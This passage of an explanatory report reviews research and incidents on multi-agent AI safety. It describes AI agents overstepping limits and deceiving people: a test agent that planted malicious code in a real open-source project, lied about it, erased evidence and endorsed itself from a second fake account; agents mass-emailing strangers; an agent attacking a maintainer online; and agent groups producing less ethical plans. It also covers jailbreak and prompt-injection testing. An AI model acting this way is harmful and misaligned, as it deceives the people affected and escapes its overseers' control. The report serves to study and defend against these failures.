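Nguyen and Husain did not also send their prompts to the models in an ordinary chat, so their results cannot show how many more of them the models would have refused there. Other researchers have compared refusals in chat and in agent use, mostly with a single model and a set of tools.

In an early study, *Evil Geniuses*, Tian, Yang and colleagues (2023) compared models on their own with multi-agent systems. They rewrote the systems' role instructions to encourage harmful answers and asked a standard set of harmful questions. GPT-4 failed to refuse 56 percent of them on its own and 82 percent inside ChatDev, a system of seven agents that imitates a software company. They concluded that more agents meant more harmful behaviour, but the systems also differed in their roles and working methods. An attacker who can rewrite role instructions already controls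 much of the system, and the models tested are now several generations old.

Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, isolated the effect of tools more carefully. They sent harmful requests from AgentHarm, a public test for agents, to eight open models and changed only what surrounded each request. The requests appeared first in an ordinary chat, then with instructions describing the model as an agent, then with a list of tools and an order to answer in words, and finally with the same tools and an order to act. The table gives refusal rates for four of the models, including those with the largest and smallest overall drops.

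| Model | Chat | Agent instructions, no tools | Tools visible, answer in words | Tools visible, order to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 39.5% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 73.0% | 29.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 98.1% | 82.6% | 79.4% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 85.0% | 78.0% |

All eight models refused less often when ordered to act than in chat, with refusal rates falling by 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points. The agent instructions alone made little difference, but refusals fell once the models could see the tools, even when they were told not to use any. The roles and backstories that CrewAI adds are therefore probably less of a problem than the tools a developer attaches.

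Rodríguez and colleagues could tell harmful from harmless requests by examining the models' internal activity, whether or not the models had tools. But when a model had tools, that activity had to indicate considerably more harm before the model refused.

In *Tool Specifications Matter*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced much of the problem to how software describes tools to a model. Llama 3.1 8B refused 58 percent of requests as a chatbot and 3 percent of the same requests as an agent. Its chatbot figure is much lower than in the table above because the researchers used different requests.

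A tool specification normally lists a function's name, purpose and inputs in a structured format meant for software. Pan and colleagues measured how well a refusal signal inside the model separated harmful from harmless requests, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. For Llama, the score fell from 0.927 in chat to 0.740 with the full agent set-up. It recovered to 0.885 when they rewrote the specifications as plain text with the same meaning, but only to 0.776 when they kept the format and replaced the words with nonsense. The format therefore mattered more than what the tools did. The researchers suggest this may be because models learn in training to treat the format as a cue to act.

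They used this result to build a safeguard called SafeKeep. The model first judges the request with the tools described in plain text, and gets the normal tool specifications only if it considers the request safe. Across four models, the average refusal rate for harmful requests rose from 23.8 to 70.6 percent. A framework could in principle do the same, because it already assembles the text sent to the model.

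Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, tested five open models on requests about finance, healthcare, education and law, and looked only at requests that a model had already refused in chat. When the models received tools, between 10 and 52 percent of the refused requests led to an unsafe tool call. The wording may explain some of these calls, since the versions with tools named specific tools and the chat versions did not. Rodríguez and colleagues avoided that problem by keeping each request the same.

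Command R 7B has the lowest figure, 10 percent, but it was not especially careful. It called a tool for only 11 percent of harmful requests, and every call was unsafe. It also used tools for only 40 percent of the harmless requests, compared with 83 percent for Llama 3.1 70B.

Safety reminders in the instructions helped some models much more than others. Gemma 3 27B made an unsafe call on 25 percent of the requests it had refused in chat when the instructions were neutral, and on 3 percent when they included the reminders. For Qwen3 14B, the figure fell only from 63 to 39 percent. A developer who relies on such a reminder needs to test it again after changing the model.

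All these chat-to-tool figures come from open models. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested more prominent systems, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, but the models had tools in every run. It scored their tool calls and final written answers separately. It did not compare chat with tool use, though later papers, including those by Gupta and colleagues and Rodríguez and colleagues, describe it as if it had.

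All six models tested sometimes refused in writing but made the forbidden tool call anyway. One wrote that it had to follow data protection rules, but also requested confidential clinical data and exported a document. This happened 219 times across the six models even with safety instructions. The researchers scored only the last message, so some of these models may have fetched the data before declining to share it. That is better than publishing the data, but the refusal would have come too late if the tool had sent an email or made a payment.

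None of these four studies of tool use ran the models in AutoGen or CrewAI, so they cannot show how much, if at all, either framework further reduces refusals. To find out, a developer could send the same harmful requests to one model in chat, to that model with tools, and to the full multi-agent system, and compare the tool calls as well as the answers.

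## A safety audit of 300 multi-agent systems

In March 2026, Wang and colleagues at Shanghai AI Laboratory published an audit of 300 automatically generated multi-agent systems. On average, the systems passed only 7.1 percent of the safety tests in TrinityGuard, the team's testing software. Most of the tests are attacks, and in some of them the testers could plant false messages, tools or memories in the system, so the pass rate does not measure how often the systems misbehave in ordinary use.

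The audit also has no single-agent comparison, so it can't show that several agents are less safe than one. In direct comparisons by other researchers, groups of agents produced more harmful output than single agents in one study and less in another. The way the agents shared information probably explains much of the difference.

### Three levels of risk

TrinityGuard covers 20 risks, which fall into three levels according to where the fault appears.

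| Level | Risks | What a test covers | Average pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Prompt injection, jailbreaking, disclosure of sensitive information, excessive agency, unauthorised code execution, hallucination, memory poisoning, tool misuse | One agent | 6.8% |
| Communication | Spread of malicious instructions, amplified misinformation, unchecked output, goal drift, message tampering, identity spoofing | One channel between two agents | 13.2% |
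| Whole system | Cascading failure, sandbox escape, insufficient monitoring, group hallucination, malicious emergence, rogue agent | A complete run | 1.3% |

Jailbreaking means wording a request so that a model breaks its own safety rules. Malicious emergence is harmful behaviour that arises only when agents interact, such as working together to get around a restriction.

Some of the risks are stages of the same problem. Hallucination is one agent inventing a fact. It becomes amplified misinformation when the next agent accepts the fact and adds to it, and group hallucination when several agents then confirm it to each other.

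### How agents spread an error

A single agent could have made the false attribution in the kettle email on its own. The other agents then made the error harder to detect.

The manager accepted the summary as fact, and when the support agent wrote the email, it could easily have changed "bridge the fuse with a piece of wire" to "restore the connection across the thermal protector". The new wording sounds more professional and omits the words that might have alarmed a reviewer. Similarly, if a forum post abuses customers of a certain nationality, an agent might summarize it as a polite statement that these customers often misuse their kettles.

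A more careful manager might ask the support agent whether the advice is sound. But the support agent has only the summary, so it may answer that the advice matches the maker's guidance. The manager then has two agents that agree, but both rely on the same anonymous post. If the shop also stores the email, an agent may later find it and treat it as the shop's established advice.

*From Spark to Fire* (2026) describes an experiment on this kind of spread, in which researchers put a false statement into the first agent's instructions and measured what share of the agents adopted it. When the agents worked in a chain, the error passed from one agent to the next. When an agent received it from several others, the repetition reinforced it.

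In a simplified version of their model, each mention independently has the same chance *p* of making the agent adopt the error. After *k* mentions, the chance of adoption is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. If *p* is 30 percent, two mentions raise the chance to 51 percent and three to about 66 percent. Repetition has this effect even if every mention comes from the same forum post. The experiment does not show how often errors arise, and an error in an agent's instructions carries more authority than one on a web page.

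*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a group chat and files. In mid-2025, four of the agents were organising an event when OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. It asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to look the list up, and Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name. The other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. They searched for the list for four days, spending more than eight hours each, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist.

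The agents in AI Village ran on models from different companies, so variety alone did not prevent the error from spreading. Reid and colleagues also cite a study by Kim and others of more than 350 models, which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. A second agent's agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, even when that agent has not seen the first one's answer.

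Later agents may not correct an early mistake either. In another study that Reid and colleagues cite, Barrak tested a system with a planner, an executor and a critic. A flawed plan in the first step was the best predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors they received.

### How TrinityGuard runs a test

For each risk, TrinityGuard has a fixed set of test cases, a way to introduce them into the system and instructions for a judge. It can also use a language model to write further attacks that suit a particular agent. In the kettle shop, a test for the spread of malicious instructions might go like this:

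1. The tester chooses the channel from the research agent to the manager.
2. TrinityGuard inserts a forged message, apparently from the research agent, that tells all agents to add a link to a fake repair service to their replies.
3. The software records the messages, the tool calls and any changes in the agents' state.
4. A language model reads the response and decides whether the system has violated the rule for this risk.
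5. TrinityGuard repeats this with other cases and channels and calculates the pass rate.

In other tests, TrinityGuard puts false entries into an agent's memory, adds a malicious tool or impersonates a trusted agent. It can also use the same judging instructions to monitor a live system without planting attacks. When monitoring, it raises alerts but does not yet block messages or isolate agents, so a developer would have to add a way to act on the alerts.

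### What the systems scored

Wang and colleagues created the 300 systems with EvoAgentX, a program that generates agent workflows. The systems covered seven fields, and average pass rates by field ranged from 5.7 percent for coding to 8.3 percent for scheduling. The database and research systems passed none of the whole-system tests.

Wang and colleagues write that pass rates for cascading failure and group hallucination were much higher than for other whole-system risks. But if all six risks count equally, an average of 1.3 percent means that none can have a pass rate above about 8 percent, so the systems did badly on all of them.

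The team also tested four official examples from AG2, a framework that grew out of AutoGen. In the financial analysis example, one agent writes code and another runs it. In the game design example, four specialist agents write a design document together. The travel planner combines a database agent, a routing agent and an agent that formats the result. The deep research example divides a question into parts, searches the web and writes a report.

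The table gives the number of tests passed for selected risks, with totals for all 20.

| Risk | Financial analysis | Game design | Travel planner | Deep research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Jailbreaking | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Sensitive information | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Excessive agency | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
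| Hallucination | 0 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Spread of malicious instructions | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Amplified misinformation | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Cascading failure | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Group hallucination | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| All 20 risks | 6 of 120 | 9 of 120 | 12 of 120 | 20 of 120 |

The deep research system did best, mainly because it invented fewer facts. Wang and colleagues credit its pairing of a researcher with a reviewer. That is plausible, but they did not test the system without the reviewer, and its web searches may also have helped.

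Agents did not always accept a false statement. The four systems passed 14 of 24 tests for amplified misinformation, by far the best result at the communication level. Yet they failed all 24 tests for group hallucination, a closely related risk. The group hallucination tests may have been harder, or the judge may have applied a stricter standard.

The results for excessive agency are also inconsistent. Wang and colleagues report high pass rates for this risk among the 300 generated systems, but the AG2 examples failed all 12 tests. Ranking the risks from either set of results would therefore be unwise.

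### Why the 7.1 percent figure is hard to interpret

An outsider can write to the kettle shop or post on a forum that its research agent might read. Forging a message between agents or editing their memory normally requires more access. Tests that use these methods are still useful, because a malicious web page could take over the research agent and make it send harmful messages. But they measure what happens after an attacker gains that access, not how often attackers would gain it.

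The average also combines very different problems. The AG2 examples failed every test for insufficient monitoring, which means not keeping adequate records of what agents do. Poor records make harm harder to discover but are not harm in themselves, yet the overall score averages these failures with ones like running an attacker's code.

Many of the AG2 results rest on very few cases. A system that resisted half of all prompt injections would still fail four out of four about one time in 16. But all four examples failed all four of their tests, and 16 failures out of 16 are much harder to attribute to luck. This evidence would be weaker if the testers used the same four prompts on each system.

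Wang and colleagues leave checking the judge's accuracy to future work. The judge would have to be wrong very often for a well-protected system to score only 7 percent on its tests. Smaller errors could still change the ranking of the seven fields, whose averages differ by less than three percentage points. Reid and colleagues warn that a judge can make the same mistakes as the system it evaluates, especially if the two share a model.

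Wang and colleagues also do not name the models they used for the agents or the judge. The sample settings on the project's GitHub page use GPT-4, a model from 2023, but nothing there confirms that the audit used it. The agents and the judge have separate settings files, so they may have run on different models. If the agents used GPT-4, a newer model might have done considerably better.

*Delegated Misalignment* (2026) shows why the missing single-agent comparison matters. It first tested single agents on 49 hazardous tasks, and even the model that refused most often refused only 59 percent of them. An audit that tested only groups of agents might have attributed those failures to teamwork.

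A program generated the 300 systems for the test, so they are not a sample of what companies use, although Wang and colleagues describe the results as evidence about current deployments. In mid-2026, Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of companies and found few that deliberately connected several agents. The systems that did so for customers often had only one agent active at a time, and each agent passed on the full original request. The source of a claim could be lost at fewer points in such a system than in the kettle shop.

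The AG2 examples are more relevant to developers, who may copy them as a starting point. They failed completely on prompt injection and jailbreaking, which is good evidence that an official sample can lack an effective defence. The results may not apply to CrewAI or LangGraph. TrinityGuard can in principle work with both, but the published case studies cover only AG2.

### How the Australian report differs

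Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute, a research organisation, wrote their August 2026 report for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. They review existing evidence rather than test systems, and classify deployments by who controls the agents.

One organisation may control all the agents, as the kettle shop does. Several organisations may agree on common rules, or agents may meet on the open internet with no shared authority. A system can move between these categories without its owner noticing. For example, if the customer with the broken kettle has her own AI assistant write to the shop, the exchange includes an agent that the shop cannot inspect or shut down.

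The table matches some of TrinityGuard's risks with the closest entries in the Australian report.

| Wang and colleagues | Reid and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Cascading failure | Cascading reliability failure |
| Amplified misinformation, group hallucination | False consensus, drift in shared understanding |
| Goal drift | Communication failure between agents |
| Disclosure of sensitive information | Leakage from one person's context to another's |
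| Insufficient monitoring | Reviewers overwhelmed by volume, or unable to reconstruct a decision |
| Jailbreaking, hallucination in one agent | Outside the report's scope |
| No direct equivalent | Sub-agents that keep running after their supervisor stops |

TrinityGuard's most striking results, such as the complete failure on jailbreaking, concern single-agent faults, which the Australian report deliberately leaves out. Reid and colleagues regard these faults as unsolved but treat them as background and refer readers to other guidance. A developer who used only their list could miss some of the most basic weaknesses in the AG2 examples.

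TrinityGuard's list has different gaps, because attacks are a poor way to find problems that arise in normal use. For example, the shop's support agent might handle two customers in the same conversation history and put one customer's address in the other's email, disclosing private information without any attack. Reid and colleagues cite a study in which models leaked private information in roughly 40 percent of meeting-summary tasks, even when explicitly instructed to protect privacy. Similarly, attacking the agents would not reveal that a reviewer had stopped reading emails after the first 300.

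Reid and colleagues particularly recommend structured handoffs, in which agents exchange forms with fixed fields instead of free text. In the kettle case, the research agent's form could require a source for each claim. The model might still list the maker as the source of the forum advice, but ordinary code could compare that entry with the web page's address. The shop would then have a chance to catch an error that the original summary didn't show.

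### One agent compared with a group

A fair comparison gives the same task to a single agent and to a group. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) proposes comparing them by dividing the group's error rate by the single agent's. A result above 1 means the group makes more errors.

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared the harmful output of agents working alone and in groups. Most of the team work at Anthropic, and their main experiment used the company's Claude Opus 4.1 for both. In ten tasks, the agents acted as consultants to a business. The researchers based these tasks on real cases in which US agencies had accused companies of breaking the law, such as a lender that had increased its profits through discrimination.

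The groups produced more effective business proposals than single agents but scored lower on ethics. A language model graded the proposals against the principles that Anthropic publishes for Claude. Human raters who did not know which system had written each proposal also scored 74 of them, giving the groups an average of 0.38 out of 1 and the single agents 0.72. These raters were not ethics experts, but their scores suggest that the gap was not solely due to the automatic grader.

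Single agents also refused more often, but the difference in refusals explained only about 22 percent of the gap in ethics scores. The rest remained when the researchers compared only the proposals that attempted the task.

Two programming tasks had more objective measures. One was to build a news recommender that maximized views, using data in which false articles tended to be more popular. The groups' recommenders attracted more views but also recommended more misinformation. The other was to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, while keeping costs down. The groups found most of the cheapest solutions, which also missed the most sepsis cases.

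The transcripts suggest how this happened. Managers divided the work into narrow subtasks, and agents that handled only finances or web searches often ignored the wider consequences. When an agent raised ethical concerns, the others sometimes stopped emailing it. In one run of the news task, an agent wrote a balanced ranking method but then approved another agent's plan that maximised misinformation. A reviewer that only checks whether the code runs does little to prevent such harm.

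The effect depended strongly on the model. With Claude Opus 4.5, the gap in ethics scores nearly disappeared in the sepsis task and in the consulting tasks, where it fell from 0.483 to 0.045 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the news task, both the single agent and the group behaved better, but the gap between them stayed the same. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini mostly showed no gap, though GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics even when it worked alone, and GPT-5-mini struggled to follow the instructions for working in a group.

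Groups can also reduce harm. Misaghi, Berkowitz and colleagues (2026), in *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology*, tested 12 models on 100 fictional patients with eye conditions. They then formed three councils of four models each. Every council worked in three steps:

1. Each model read the full case and gave its own diagnosis and treatment plan.
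2. Each model reviewed and ranked all four answers without knowing who had written them.
3. A chair read the case, the answers and the reviews, and wrote the final answer.

The councils gave harmful advice less often than their members did on average.

| Council | Harmful answers, members alone | Harmful answers, council | Council's rate divided by members' rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading commercial models | 22.5% | 10.0% | 0.44 |
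| Faster commercial models | 31.8% | 16.0% | 0.50 |
| Open models | 38.5% | 22.0% | 0.57 |

Two language models judged the answers by comparing them with notes from eye specialists. They agreed only moderately on what counted as harmful, but both found less harm from all three councils. When a council gave harmful advice, the problem was more often an omission, such as a missing treatment step. Misaghi and colleagues suggest that the models may discard a useful point when too few of them mention it.

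A council can do worse than its best member. GPT-5.2 alone gave harmful advice 7 percentage points less often than the council it belonged to. A clinic with access to GPT-5.2 would have done better to use it alone, especially since a council needs nine model calls per case.

The councils avoided several of the problems in the kettle shop and in the groups that Shen and colleagues studied. Every member saw the whole case and answered before reading the others' opinions, and the chair could return to the original facts. The models and tasks also differed, so no one has shown that these differences explain the opposite results. The councils also had no tools and faced no attackers. Still, the kettle shop could easily copy part of the design by giving the support agent the customer's message and both web pages, and asking it to check the repair advice before it reads the research agent's summary.

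## Agents that published unwanted content in public

Between December 2025 and July 2026, agents sent unsolicited thank-you notes to famous programmers, published a personal attack on a volunteer, and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer of a software project. An ordinary content classifier would probably have passed both the notes and the attack. In the third case, the testers had switched off filters that might have caught the agent's malicious code, but the friendly comments it posted in support of that code looked harmless.

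None of these agents is known to have run on AutoGen, CrewAI or LangGraph, so the incidents are examples of a missing check rather than a fault in one of those frameworks.

### Unsafe text and unwanted text

Some text, such as a death threat, is harmful in almost any email, whoever sends it. A content classifier suits this problem because the evidence is in the text itself.

Other text is unwanted only because of its context. "Thank you for your years of work" is pleasant from a colleague but a nuisance from a program writing to hundreds of strangers. To tell the two apart, a check needs information about who is writing, whether the recipient agreed to hear from them, and how many other people are getting the same message.

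The kettle shop could easily make this kind of mistake by emailing "Your kettle is ready to collect" to anyone other than the customer whose kettle is ready. The shop's order database has the information needed to prevent this, but a classifier that reads only the sentence lacks it.

### Thank-you notes from AI Village

AI Village is the public experiment whose agents spent four days looking for an invented contact list. Around 25 December 2025, its agents had a new goal, to perform "random acts of kindness". On Christmas Day, Rob Pike, who helped create the Go programming language, received an email from a sender identified as "Claude Opus 4.5 Model". The email, which celebrated many of his achievements according to Gizmodo's *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent's Unsolicited Act of Kindness*, made him furious.

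The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) investigated the email the next day and traced it to AI Village and to Sage, the non-profit that built the project. The unrequested email was not presented as coming from a person. It carried a notice that conversations with the system are public by default, so any reply from Pike might have appeared online.

Other programmers received emails too. In a summary quoted in It's FOSS's *Co-Creator of Go Language is Rightly Furious*, AI Village wrote that the agents took their goal to mean "send hundreds of unsolicited emails to famous programmers". Guido van Rossum, who created Python, and Dan Abramov, a well-known web developer, also complained.

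People set the goal, so human instruction was part of the cause, but according to AI Village, the agents chose the method and the recipients. The instruction was open enough to leave much to the model's judgment. A person given the same goal would probably have known that sending a four-hundredth thank-you note was no longer kind.

Even a perfectly accurate content classifier would have let the email to Pike through, because it contained praise and nothing unsafe. A classifier that checks one email at a time also can't detect that the agents have sent hundreds of others.

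The email tool could have prevented most of the trouble by accepting only the addresses of people who had signed up or written first, and by limiting the number of emails per day. Asking a person to approve each email is less reliable, since a reviewer who saw only the note to Pike might have found it charming and approved it.

After the complaints, according to the same summary, the agents designed ways to ask for consent and built a prototype of an opt-in platform. It is less clear what Sage itself changed. The agents' new plan was sensible, but they could drop it when they received their next goal.

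### A hostile post about a volunteer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026, an account named MJ Rathbun proposed a small change to make the library faster. The change was for a task labelled "Good first issue", which projects use to mark work that suits newcomers. PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request* explains that Shambaugh closed the request because the task was open only to human contributors.

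The account replied with a link to a blog post about Shambaugh. Willison (2026) judged that the account was an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source program that people use to run their own agents. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* quotes the opening of the post, which named Shambaugh and claimed he had rejected good code because he did not want contributions from AI agents. The post also accused him of "gatekeeping".

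Shambaugh called the post an attempt to damage his reputation. In a passage that jmason.ie (2026) quotes, he said a person who found it through a web search would be confused, but he hoped they would ask him about it or look up the original discussion. He was less sure about other agents. An employer's screening agent, for example, might just add "accused of prejudice" to its summary of a job applicant.

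The agent's operator later came forward anonymously. According to Shambaugh's follow-up, which Longterm Wiki has copied, the operator described the agent as a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. It ran on an isolated virtual machine and had its own accounts. The operator switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. The model that wrote the post is therefore unknown.

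The isolation protected the operator's private data but not Shambaugh, because the agent could still publish under its own name without anyone's approval.

It is also uncertain how much of this the agent decided for itself. The rejected code and the post are well documented, but outsiders can't verify whether the anonymous operator suggested, edited or wrote the post. 404 Media calls MJ Rathbun an "alleged AI agent" and notes that Moltbook, a social network for agents, contained a lot of human activity presented as AI. Even an operator who never mentioned Shambaugh could have given the agent a role that encouraged it to fight back.

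A filter with Microsoft's four main categories would probably have passed the post, because the quoted opening is angry but contains no slur, threat or sexual material. A stricter filter for attacks on named people might have flagged it, but it would also flag a negative restaurant review or a fair complaint about a politician.

Fact-checking would not have helped much either. The post's central complaint was close to the truth: Shambaugh had closed the request because it came from an AI agent. The post was unfair because it judged his character from a rule about one beginner's task. A simpler safeguard would be to require approval before an agent publishes anything about a named private person. But that safeguard depends on the operator, and this agent's operator left it running for six days after the post appeared, without explaining why. The agent went on posting about the dispute.

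The technology site Ars Technica covered the story and attributed several sentences to Shambaugh that he never wrote. Shambaugh says in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that his blog blocks AI agents from reading it. He suspects that the reporters asked ChatGPT or a similar tool for quotations and that it made some up when it could not open the page. Ars Technica admitted that the quotations were AI fabrications and withdrew the article.

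The invented quotations were mild and sensible, such as a warning that inaccurate content can become part of a lasting public record. No classifier would flag such a sentence, and the human journalists did not notice anything wrong. A program that searched the original blog post for each quotation would have found the problem in seconds.

### Fake identities in a British security test

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, gave agents a hacking exercise on a simulated computer network. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the exercise. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

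The actions occurred in nine of 43 runs with Mythos 5 and one of 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol, but most of them came from a single Mythos 5 agent. AISI does not present the figures as a comparison of the two models, and The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) cautions that the models may not have been tested under the same conditions.

In the most serious run, the agent wrongly concluded that it could complete the exercise by getting malicious code into a real open-source project, and it proposed a change with the code hidden inside. Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, noticed the code and publicly warned the maintainer. The agent replied that the code was there by accident and rewrote its earlier work to remove the evidence. Then, posing as an ordinary user on a second account, it posted that it had reviewed the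 change and found nothing wrong, and it used the first account to thank that user for the independent verification.

SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that Demir told Reuters he had begun to doubt his own conclusion under the pressure. He tested the code again and confirmed that it was malicious, and the maintainer rejected it. The agent had also sent deceptive emails to the maintainer and another developer. AISI found no evidence of lasting harm but admits that in several cases it was narrowly avoided and that this depended on people staying alert.

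To measure the most the models could do, AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the companies' cyber classifiers, which detect help with hacking. No system monitored the runs as they happened. The activity began on 25 July. AISI discovered it on 28 July, when its security team noticed unusual data transfers, and stopped all the runs within an hour.

Nobody told the agent to deceive anyone, or told it not to. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the agents believe they could not finish the exercise by permitted means. AISI thinks this mistake contributed, though it can't be the whole explanation, because agents also went too far in runs with complete instructions.

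The outcome might have been different with the safeguards on. Anthropic says its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026). The claim is plausible for the malicious code, which is unsafe in itself, but Anthropic is describing its own product, and flagging an action doesn't necessarily stop it in time.

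The comments are a harder case because "I reviewed this and found nothing wrong" is a common sentence on a site where programmers share code. Here it was a lie, because one agent controlled both accounts, but a classifier that read each comment separately would have no basis for flagging it. A check on the agent's tools could have detected that it was posting under two names, and a rule of one account per agent would have prevented the fake endorsement.

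It is also unclear what the agent believed was real. Shortly before it proposed the malicious change, it reasoned that GitHub, which hosts the project, was probably "genuinely real", yet at other times it treated its targets as part of the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in a simulation to study this. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar results.

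In one variation, the researchers edited the model's summary of its work so far to state that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model attacked just as often, The Indian Express reports. The targets were in fact simulated, so the model was right whenever it concluded that they were, but its reasons were bad and would also have led it to attack real people. An operator therefore can't rely on a warning in the agent's context as a substitute for a check outside the model.

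AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026), AISI announced that it had tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and revised how it designs tests, and that it could resume most of its evaluations. The Hacker News reports that AISI had been planning a list of permitted websites since April but had prioritised building harder exercises.

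AISI has also been working on a second model that reviews each action before the agent carries it out. AISI concedes that this is difficult in a hacking exercise, where permitted and forbidden actions both look like attacks. AISI has to give the reviewer a list of the computers and people that belong to the exercise. If the reviewer relied instead on the agent's own account, which described the maintainer as part of the simulation, it might approve the attack.

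## Why a weak model makes an unreliable agent

A weak model makes an unreliable agent mainly because an agent has to get many steps right in a row. A model that gets 95 percent of its steps right could finish only about a third of its 20-step tasks, though it may look good in a demonstration. Small models also skip tool calls, invent tool names and repeat actions that have already failed.

An unreliable agent is not necessarily less safe. In several tests, attackers succeeded more often against the more capable models, partly because weak models often fail at harmful tasks as well as harmless ones. A model's refusals depend heavily on its safety training, and training it to be a better agent can undo some of that safety training.

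### How small errors add up

If each step of a task succeeds independently with probability *p*, and a single error ruins the task, then a task of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*^*n*.

| Success per step | 7-step task | 20-step task | Length at which half of all tasks fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 48% | 12% | about 7 steps |
| 95% | 70% | 36% | about 14 steps |
| 99% | 93% | 82% | about 69 steps |
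| 99.9% | 99% | 98% | about 693 steps |

The last column comes from solving *p*^*n* = 0.5, which gives *n* = ln 0.5 / ln *p*. When errors are rare, *n* is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length of task that an agent completes half the time. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses the same reasoning to argue that small gains in step accuracy, which look unimpressive on short tests, can make a large difference on long tasks.

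The request in the kettle case took seven model calls. If each call succeeds 99 percent of the time, the whole run succeeds 93 percent of the time. If the shop saves money by giving the research agent a model that succeeds on only 90 percent of calls, the run's success rate drops to 77 percent, even though that agent makes only two of the seven calls.

Real agents do not follow the formula exactly, because they can notice an error and try again. Suppose an agent with 95 percent accuracy per step notices every error and can retry each step once, with the same chance of success. It then completes 95 percent of 20-step tasks, compared with 36 percent without retries. If it notices only half of its errors, it completes 59 percent. Retries therefore help much less when a model is bad at spotting its own mistakes.

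One error can also cause others, since a wrong order number in step 2 can spoil every later step that uses it. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers, describes a "no-recovery bottleneck" in which most agents have little ability to detect an early error and go back, so long tasks fail more often than a constant error rate would predict.

Dependence between steps can also make the formula too pessimistic. If 5 percent of steps fail, but the failures all occur in the same 5 percent of runs, the other 95 percent of runs succeed. In *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.3 on tasks with one round of tool calls and 51.2 on tasks with seven. If each round succeeded independently 82.3 percent of the time, the seven-round score would be only about 26. One likely reason for the smaller drop is that an agent can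 misread the request only once per task, however long the task is. Most of the tasks had one to three rounds, though, so the seven-round score probably rests on few cases.

When failures cluster on particular tasks, an operator also gains less by rerunning a failed task. *The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on 108 office and technical tasks, such as running the homework programs that students had emailed in and entering their grades. The agents ran on an extended version of OpenAI's Agents SDK, and each model tried every task three times.

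| Model | Average success | Solved at least once in three tries | Solved all three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 38.6% | 51.9% | 20.4% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 26.2% | 39.8% | 13.0% |
| GPT-5 | 30.6% | 43.5% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 14.5% | 23.1% | 5.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% | 21.3% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.7% | 8.3% | 0.0% |

If Claude 4.5 Sonnet had a 38.6 percent chance of success on every attempt at every task, it would solve about 77 percent of tasks at least once in three attempts and 6 percent all three times. It actually solves 52 percent at least once and 20 percent all three times, because it does some tasks dependably and fails others every time, and more attempts do little to help with those it always fails.

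In each pair of models from the same company, the smaller model solved fewer tasks and was less consistent on the ones it could solve. GPT-5 solved 47 tasks at least once and 18 every time, while GPT-5 mini solved 25 at least once and 6 every time. These are 2025 models, and newer ones would probably score higher, but an operator still needs to know whether an agent that succeeded once will succeed again.

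### Tool calls that never happen

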